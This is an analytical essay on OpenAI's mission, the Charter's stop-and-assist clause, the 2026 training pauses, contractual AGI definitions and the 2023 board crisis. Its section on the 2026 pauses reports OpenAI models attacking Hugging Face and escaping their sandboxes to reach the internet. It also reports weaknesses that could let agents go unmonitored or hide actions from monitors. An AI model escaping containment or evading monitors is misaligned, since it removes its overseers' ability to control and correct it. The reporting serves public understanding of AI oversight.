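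Whether the two-year condition is met depends on what "success" means. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI and Anthropic each a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The two would mostly succeed or fail together because they use similar methods and hardware, so say there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Anthropic is over the 50% threshold if success means building AGI at all, but if it means building AGI *first*, two evenly matched companies split that 65%, and Anthropic's chance is about 32%.

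On the stricter reading, no rival can trigger the clause in an even race, because at most one company can have a better-than-even chance of being first. OpenAI would have to step aside only once it had more or less lost, when it would give up little by doing so. Yet companies are most tempted to skip precautions in a close race, and OpenAI gave that danger as its reason for the promise.

On the looser reading, the clause can apply in a close race, but the words "before we do" still imply that the rival is ahead. In 2026 it was hard for anyone to tell who was ahead, though OpenAI published scores in November showing how well its underlying models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for this and adding "More than Anthropic did!"

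The odds also depend on the Charter's definition of AGI. A forecaster who thinks it includes physical work will give any company a much lower chance of success in the next two years. So the clause could have applied to Anthropic in 2026 if a neutral judge had read "success" loosely, expected AGI soon, and found Anthropic both trustworthy and ahead. OpenAI never appointed a neutral judge, and its own managers had strong reasons to read the terms more strictly.

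### The case for speed

OpenAI has given several reasons why its mission requires it to move quickly. The oldest is the Charter's claim that influence requires leadership. This claim has some merit. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and he would probably not have had that audience as the head of a small policy institute.

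But every laboratory can reason the same way, and when several do, each one's effort to stay ahead gives the others a reason to speed up. Murgia (2026) argues in the Financial Times article *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic has produced this kind of race towards ever more powerful models.

Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI updated its safety framework, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless competitor could then lower OpenAI's standards, even though OpenAI's place at the frontier was supposed to raise everyone else's. The Charter doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI promised to stop competing only with a careful rival. If a reckless one came close to AGI, OpenAI would presumably keep competing, and it could argue that the mission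 required it to go faster.

OpenAI's second argument concerns *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI can't foresee every problem from theory and has to test systems in the real world. If it releases each system while the stakes are still fairly low, it can discover misuse and faults while they are easy to fix. Schools, employers and governments can also adjust a little at a time, which gives society some practice before anyone builds AGI.

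In *Our principles* (2026), Altman calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out, and he traces it to GPT-2. He now considers the worry about releasing that model "misplaced", but it led OpenAI to publish GPT-2 in stages. Iterative deployment therefore began as a way to release a system more slowly.

The argument also assumes that each system is a good guide to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi considers this assumption far too strong. He argues that AI development has already had several abrupt changes and will have more, and that many current trends in AI behaviour could reverse, perhaps suddenly, once systems are capable enough. If he is right, people might trust a sixth release because the first five were safe, even though it behaves quite differently.

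Some dangers also appear before a model is released and people can learn from it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, before the public had a chance to adapt to them.

Even where iterative deployment works, OpenAI has used it to justify more speed than it supports. It is a reason to keep the steps small and to release each system soon after building it, but not to build the next one quickly. Altman writes that society and technology evolve together "and that requires time", which if anything favours longer gaps between the steps.

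The third argument is that starting sooner makes the transition more gradual. Altman made it in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for the move from the first AGI to much more powerful successors to be slow. Part of his reasoning was that an early start leaves less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of powerful hardware that developers have not yet put to use.

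Suppose the hardware available for AI doubles every year. If a developer trains a new model each year, everyone can see what changes with each doubling. If all developers instead wait four years and then use all the hardware available, the first new model will be trained with 16 times as much computing power as the last, and the changes from all four doublings will arrive together.

This argument works only if the hardware would accumulate anyway. AI developers are among its biggest buyers, and if they had all waited, chipmakers would have had less reason to build so much of it. In *Our principles* Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and building data centres around the world. He argues that cheap and plentiful computing will spread prosperity. That may be true, but the spending also adds to the stock of hardware that a sudden advance in methods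 could exploit.

Starting early also leaves less time for safety research. If researchers need fifteen years to learn how to control AGI, they would have enough time before a sudden transition in twenty years but not before a gradual one that finishes in ten. Altman can reply that the extra years would be mostly wasted, because researchers learn little without powerful systems to study. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whether safety research mainly lacks time or mainly lacks systems to experiment on. The answer has probably shifted since 2023, now that researchers have very capable systems to examine.

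### The missing clause in "Our principles"

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026. It has the same mission sentence as the Charter and covers many of the same topics, but omits the Charter's stop-and-assist clause.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity, with a definition of AGI | The same, without a definition |
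| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | No promise to step aside; OpenAI expects to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" |
| OpenAI's own position | On the cutting edge of capabilities | Products for as many people as possible, and "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" |
| Loyalty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | Neither appears |
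| Concentration of power | Avoid enabling it | Resist it through wide access and democratic decisions |
| Changes of approach | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will update its positions and be open about when, how and why |

OpenAI could appeal to its mission to defend omitting the stop-and-assist clause. Desmarais quotes a post on Altman's personal blog in which Altman says AGI has a "ring of power" about it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for no one to have the ring. The clause would have OpenAI support a single project, which might leave that project's owners with enormous power. Someone who had come to fear concentrated power more than a hurried race could drop the clause and still believe they were serving humanity.

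But Altman doesn't make this argument in *Our principles*, which promises transparency about changes to OpenAI's operating principles but never mentions the Charter or the clause. The German technology site heise, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), suggests another possible motive for the new emphasis on sharing power: OpenAI was responding to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

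It is unclear which of the two documents governs OpenAI. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. OpenAI wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI, and omitting a promise from a later document is not the usual way to cancel it. But Altman introduces the new list as "the principles that guide our work", and companies normally act on their latest statement of policy. The two texts conflict most sharply in the situation the clause was written for, where the Charter contains an instruction to stop competing and *Our principles* contains only a general expectation of working with others.

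OpenAI could say in one sentence whether the new principles replaced the Charter. If they did, OpenAI reworded its commitments. If both are in force, its website still includes the promise to stop competing, but OpenAI describes its work without mentioning it. Until OpenAI clarifies this, Altman and his colleagues can rely on whichever text suits them, unless the Foundation's board tells them otherwise.

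### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI began to derive the opposite strategy from its mission. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, later said the company had redirected a quarter of its production engineers to security work around then.

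OpenAI paused a second time in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models, then set teams of AI agents to break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that some agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no easy way for agents to escape and also hide their actions from its monitors.

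OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, resumed training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

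OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This delayed OpenAI's next release but did not end the series. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. In *AI #197*, thezvi described it as the latest frontier model and found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

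Experts interviewed by the Russian station Business FM about OpenAI's September pause doubted that the company was really willing to give its competitors time, and suspected that publicity was part of the motive, according to BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026). OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. The company could not have known at the start how long the repairs would take, and withholding a finished model is expensive, even if eleven days makes the loss look modest. OpenAI also ruled out listing its shares in 2026, citing safety.

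The pauses show that OpenAI can slow down when its managers think it has to. They are weaker evidence about its mission, because an ordinary company whose products kept breaking into other people's computers would also stop to fix them, if only to avoid being sued. The pauses also had little to do with OpenAI's 2018 promise. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had escaped control, and it did not suggest that a rival should go ahead in its place.

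OpenAI made these decisions itself. It says that its decisions about whether a model is safe enough "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee is best placed to correct the managers, but "may" leaves room for decisions that neither group examines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually match the evidence-based safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would be much harder to reinterpret than a promise to be careful, provided that someone outside the project reads the documents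 and can block the run.

### The proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, a short OpenAI post on how far AI should go. They wrote that AI should increase people's power over their own lives and leave them in control. They called this "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Companies rarely say so openly that one belief supports two opposite strategies.

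They proposed two rules for all the leading laboratories. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second would require a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

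They suggested setting the thresholds using *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average value of −ln *p*. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

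Measuring perplexity would be more informative than counting how much computing power a developer uses, because it also reflects better methods. But thezvi points out that it covers only the first stage of training, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's own graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

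Altman and Brockman also left out the details that would make the rules binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore thought the post belonged in a satirical newspaper because Altman was worrying about the speed of a technology he was building himself.

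Altman conceded much of this when he shared the post. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him calling it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman also answered the charge that OpenAI should slow down by itself, arguing that a cautious laboratory falls behind unless the others follow the same rules. That worry is reasonable, but in the stop-and-assist clause OpenAI promised to accept falling behind if the project in front was careful enough. OpenAI made that promise alone in 2018 and attached a rough number to it, while the limits it proposed in 2026 depend on its competitors agreeing and have no number yet.

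## The meaning of AGI in OpenAI's mission and contracts

The mission sentence depends on one technical term, AGI, which OpenAI has defined in its Charter since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But OpenAI and Microsoft three times changed how their contracts used the term, and OpenAI's leaders began to describe AGI in ways that nobody could test. Changes like these could redefine the mission without any amendment.

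### Checking the Charter's definition

The Charter's definition does not specify whether "most" work should be measured by jobs, hours or wages, all of which economists already count. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all desk work but no physical work, and that desk workers make up 45% of the workforce and earn 60% of the wages. The system meets the definition if you count wages but not if you count workers. It is also unclear whether "humans" means average or top performers, and it is easier to beat the average bookkeeper than the best one.

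The range of work also changes. Two centuries ago most people farmed. Machines now do much of that work far better, and people have moved into other jobs. If that happens again, a system could meet the definition for the jobs of 2018 but not for the jobs people hold ten years later.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the practical question of whether anyone can measure if an AI system outperforms humans before companies deploy it, or while laws and ethical concerns slow its use. For example, a system might outperform every surgeon in trials but never operate on a patient because no hospital is allowed to use it.

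OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, partly tests whether a system meets the company's definition of AGI. It grades AI systems on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. But Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, points out that these are one-off tasks, not whole jobs held over months. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a system outperforms people at individual tasks, but weaker evidence that it is "highly autonomous", as the definition requires.

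Other definitions of AGI use different thresholds. METR describes a 2023 Google DeepMind framework with five levels of AGI, the lowest of which covers systems that match unskilled people at non-physical tasks. The framework placed ChatGPT at that level, so on this scale a weak form of AGI already existed. OpenAI has also used looser wording. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) called it AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, includes a chess program. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Altman wanted to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which seems to treat AGI more as a product than as a milestone.

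### The Microsoft agreements

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI technologies", according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The contract became public during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026) reports that the companies used the Charter's definition almost word for word, but with "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. Several specialised systems might together satisfy the Charter, but the contract seems to require a single system that can do most work.

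In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system. OpenAI said Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

Under those terms, Microsoft would have lost its claim to OpenAI's most valuable technology if the board declared AGI, and the nonprofit would have gained control of it. This protected the mission, because the investor that had paid for much of the work could not own the result. But it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and three of the six directors were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. According to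 Fortune (2025), people saw the board's power as leverage over Microsoft, which was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

The companies agreed a different test in 2023, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, had a right to receive, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the sum as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's. On that account, a system had to meet both conditions, and commentators leave out the first when they shorten the test, as they often do, to "AGI means $100 billion in profit".

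The profit figure was based on what OpenAI had promised investors. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times the investment. From 2025, the target would rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. If the AGI threshold rose with the target, it would more than double in four years.

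The profit test favoured Microsoft because OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems could earn everything OpenAI owed Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from a declaration than under the 2019 terms. The Decoder, citing The Information's source, reports that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030 whether or not OpenAI declared AGI. The nonprofit lost most from this change, because a system could meet the Charter's definition years before it met the profit condition, and Microsoft would keep its rights until then. OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

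In October 2025 the companies changed the process again. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the criteria they would use. Edwards (2025) noted in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the panel's decision would trigger "major shifts in how the companies share technology and revenue".

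If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose three things:

- its share of OpenAI's revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%, though OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period;
- its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through Azure, its cloud service;
- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

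OpenAI would gain from all three changes but could no longer bring them about by itself. As a shareholder, Microsoft would also recover part of its loss. On every $100 of revenue, OpenAI would keep the $20 it had been paying Microsoft, and Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% would entitle it to about $5 of that.

The announcement gave neither the panel nor anyone else a way to start the process if OpenAI built AGI but didn't declare it. The licence mattered more to the mission because it would now give Microsoft access to AGI, which OpenAI had previously excluded. OpenAI extended the licence to 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

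In February 2026 Microsoft published a joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, as did The Verge in an article reproduced by TechYes (2026).

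A declaration of AGI therefore no longer affects what OpenAI owes Microsoft. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early, and Microsoft gave up payments that could have continued long after 2030 if AGI was slow to arrive.

### From a "sloppy term" to a "spiritual concept"

OpenAI's leaders were also changing how they talked about AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). That month he also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". He preferred a five-level scale that OpenAI had drawn up in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. The scale runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, but Fortune (2024) pointed out that it does not include the term AGI. Altman said each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people.

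In August 2025, CNBC asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, brought the world closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he answered, according to a copy of the CNBC report on Newsio (2025), because different companies define it differently. Expectations also seem to keep rising. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he says that many people would have accepted systems like GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier.

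Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was more suspicious. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, he told Fortune that dismissing the term was a way for OpenAI "to steer clear of regulation" while it built ever more powerful models. Both explanations could be true, since a company can have a sound objection to a word and also find it convenient to drop it.

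During the Musk trial, Greg Brockman said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, explaining that its models were capable but "not fully connected to the world", according to TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). When OpenAI later launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

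Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but did not formally declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

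Brockman may be right about Astra, but OpenAI did not publicly test it against the Charter's definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI did publish a remarkable score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but that score is poor evidence of how well Astra can do the work of nurses or accountants.

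### Whether money loosened the term

Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the April amendment and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era. It says that these dates show a sequence and not a motive, but readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had loosened the term for money.

The simplest version of that charge, that OpenAI wanted to profit from a loose definition of AGI, has the incentives backwards. Before April 2026, declaring AGI might have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but OpenAI did not declare it. The 2023 profit test clearly reflected investors' interests, but it made AGI harder to declare.

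Until April 2026, claiming that AGI had arrived could have started a dispute with Microsoft or, after October 2025, led to an expert review. By September, Brockman could make the claim without either risk. OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June to list its shares, so it had a reason to impress investors. This doesn't show that Brockman was insincere, but it makes his claim weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been.

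OpenAI can reply that payments should never have depended on a contested scientific term. Two companies that spend billions on data centres need to know what they will owe each other, and a judge would struggle to decide whether a system outperforms humans at most work. This is a good defence of the April amendment. Whether Microsoft receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity, so a fixed end date is a better rule.

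The vagueness of the AGI trigger is a weaker defence of the changes to the licence. OpenAI had excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence because of its mission, and if the trigger was too vague, the companies could have written a more exact one instead of removing the exclusion. They were more exact elsewhere in the October 2025 agreement, where they set limits on computing power for any AGI that Microsoft tried to build with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

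The companies' financial interests explain much of how the contracts treated AGI, but there is little evidence that OpenAI changed the Charter's definition for money. It is also less clear now who has the authority to interpret the term. In 2023, on the *Our structure* page of its website, OpenAI gave the nonprofit's board the authority to decide when AGI had arrived. In the current version, OpenAI states the mission but does not define AGI or name anyone to make that decision.

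### What the mission requires

The meaning of AGI still has legal consequences. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. To do that, they need some view of whether the systems they are deciding about are AGI.

If Astra is AGI, OpenAI has to ensure that a product it already sells benefits all of humanity. Its directors would need to ask who can use Astra, what it costs, and who suffers when it goes wrong. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying subscribers and developers within days. It can defend a staged release as a safety measure, but it would also need a plan for how people who never pay for Astra will benefit. Its promise to stop competing with a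 rival that came close to building AGI first would no longer have much force, because OpenAI would already have built it. Microsoft would have a licence to the technology, which the 2019 terms would have excluded once the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI.

If AGI is still years away, the mission is mainly about preparation. Today's products matter because they bring in money and experience, and directors could accept some harm now if they thought it would help OpenAI handle AGI well later. OpenAI says in its Charter that AI will have a broad impact on society before AGI, but it promises only to "strive to lead" in areas that fit its mission. The Charter's promise to stop competing would still apply.

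If AGI has no agreed meaning, directors can choose whichever reading suits the decision they are making. Suppose they have to decide whether to release a powerful model with a known security weakness. A director who thinks the model is AGI might vote to wait, because a mistake could harm the people the mission is supposed to benefit. Another, who thinks AGI is five years away, might vote to release it, because a delay could make OpenAI lose its place at the frontier. Both would be considering only the mission. A third, guided by Altman's goal of a personal AGI for everyone, might favour whichever option gave more people access to the product.

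OpenAI could reduce this freedom without settling what AGI is. For example, it could promise to treat each of its most capable models as AGI when making safety decisions, whatever its executives call them in public. If a model turned out not to be AGI, the main downside would be some unnecessary caution.

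## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and declared its commitment to the mission. By Monday, most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to resign, and they also appealed to the mission, though only the board had the legal power to decide what it required. By Wednesday, Altman had his job back.

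### The board's formal position

The nonprofit's directors controlled every part of OpenAI. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit wholly owned a small company that ran the capped-profit business as its general partner, while the other partners only supplied money. The same small company also managed a subsidiary. Microsoft owned 49% of that subsidiary, according to the paper, but had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

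OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, not to investors. Any company's board can dismiss a chief executive without proving wrongdoing. Shareholders who dislike the decision can usually vote the directors out, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Altman had presented this arrangement as a safeguard. In June 2023 he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

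In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members, who were also responsible for deciding when the company had achieved AGI. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors made up half the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several directors left and the remaining majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

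### Five days in November

On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three others had also left, including the director of research.

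On Saturday the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Sutskever's deposition. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive and that he himself was very unhappy with the idea. The talks soon collapsed over what he called practical obstacles. Toner publicly disputed his account, Marketing AI Institute reports. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Murati was pressing the board to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. PYMNTS reported that even Shear promised to investigate how the directors had handled the dismissal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust".

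On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. The same day, OpenAI's employees said in a public letter that they might resign and follow Altman and Brockman unless every director stepped down and the two men returned. More than half the staff had signed when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the text, and the total later passed 700 out of about 770. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting for the dismissal. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them it would offer them all jobs.

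Many of the signatories also stood to make money if OpenAI survived. The company had been arranging a tender offer that would let employees sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A job at Microsoft would replace their salaries, but not necessarily the value of those shares. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter might have meant more if the employees had not had a financial interest in selling their shares.

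The board was still holding out on Tuesday and was ready to test whether employees would quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were considering legal action to force a reversal. The two sides reached an agreement that night, reported on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

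### "Consistent with the mission"

In their letter, the employees accused the directors of undermining both the mission and the company. They claimed the board had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Toner doesn't deny saying something like this. She explained the remark in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Kanebridge News republished as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. A lawyer for OpenAI had warned the directors that they could be in breach of their legal duties if the company fell apart, which she took as an attempt to intimidate them. She said she had meant that OpenAI's continued existence was not, by definition, necessary for AGI to benefit humanity. She added that everyone had worked hard to keep the company going.

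Sutskever remembered the exchange slightly differently. In his deposition, he said the executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying, even more bluntly than this, that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case.

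Toner's remark is hard to fault as a reading of OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI accepted that others might fulfil its mission when it promised to stop competing with a careful rival. If OpenAI could never close, even when closing would serve its mission, it would be putting its own survival ahead of that mission.

It is hard to argue that humanity would have gained from OpenAI's collapse that week. Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work inside an ordinary corporation, with no nonprofit board above them. If the directors had held out and the employees had left as they threatened, the directors would still have run the charity but would no longer have overseen the research.

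At the trial in 2026, Sutskever told the jury that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Toner had argued in 2023 that the mission was larger than the company. Toner's claim would justify letting OpenAI close, while Sutskever's could justify giving up the legal structure that OpenAI's founders had set up to protect the mission.

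### What each side was arguing

The directors reasoned that OpenAI's structure protects humanity only if the board can check whether the managers are serving the mission. The board learns most of what it knows about the company from the chief executive, so it can't make that check if it can't believe him. On this view, the mission required a chief executive whom the board could trust, even if replacing Altman did the company some harm.

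This argument depends on whether Altman misled the board and whether sudden dismissal was the best remedy. The directors could, for instance, have demanded that other executives report to them directly. Toner later said that the board had been trying to set up better procedures for some time, and that it acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop it if he had found out.

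The employees who signed the letter argued that humanity would benefit from AGI only if capable and careful people built it, and they believed OpenAI had brought such people together. In their view, the directors were breaking up that team by dismissing its leader without giving evidence, so the mission required the directors to resign.

The employees' argument that their leaving would wreck the mission was weak because they were largely creating that danger themselves. Their threat to leave showed that they were powerful, but not that they were right. Still, the directors had asked several hundred people to accept the removal of their chief executive based on one sentence about candour, and it was reasonable for employees to want a fuller explanation.

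Not everyone who worked at OpenAI thought the mission depended on its commercial growth. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in 2026 that developing commercial products required huge amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

People on both sides had something at stake. Many employees had shares to sell. The independent directors had none, but Toner had a personal reason to want Altman gone, because he had tried to remove her from the board weeks earlier. The OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about dangerous AI. Sutskever owned shares, so he voted against his own financial interest. He later testified that he had not been worried about losing them,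 and by the trial he valued them at about $7 billion.

### Lost trust or a dispute over the mission

Much of the early coverage described a fight between caution and growth. Aprill and colleagues cite a New York Times report that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. The dispute over Toner's seat fits this account. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and blamed the launch of ChatGPT for hurrying other companies. Altman told her she had harmed OpenAI, then tried to persuade other directors to remove her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misled one of them about another's opinion of Toner.

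Toner insists that they dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that the content of her paper had nothing to do with it. In a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she gave several examples:

- the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter;
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in the company;
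- he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

The directors also had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, who began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its evidence came from Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not checked her claims with the other people involved and had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

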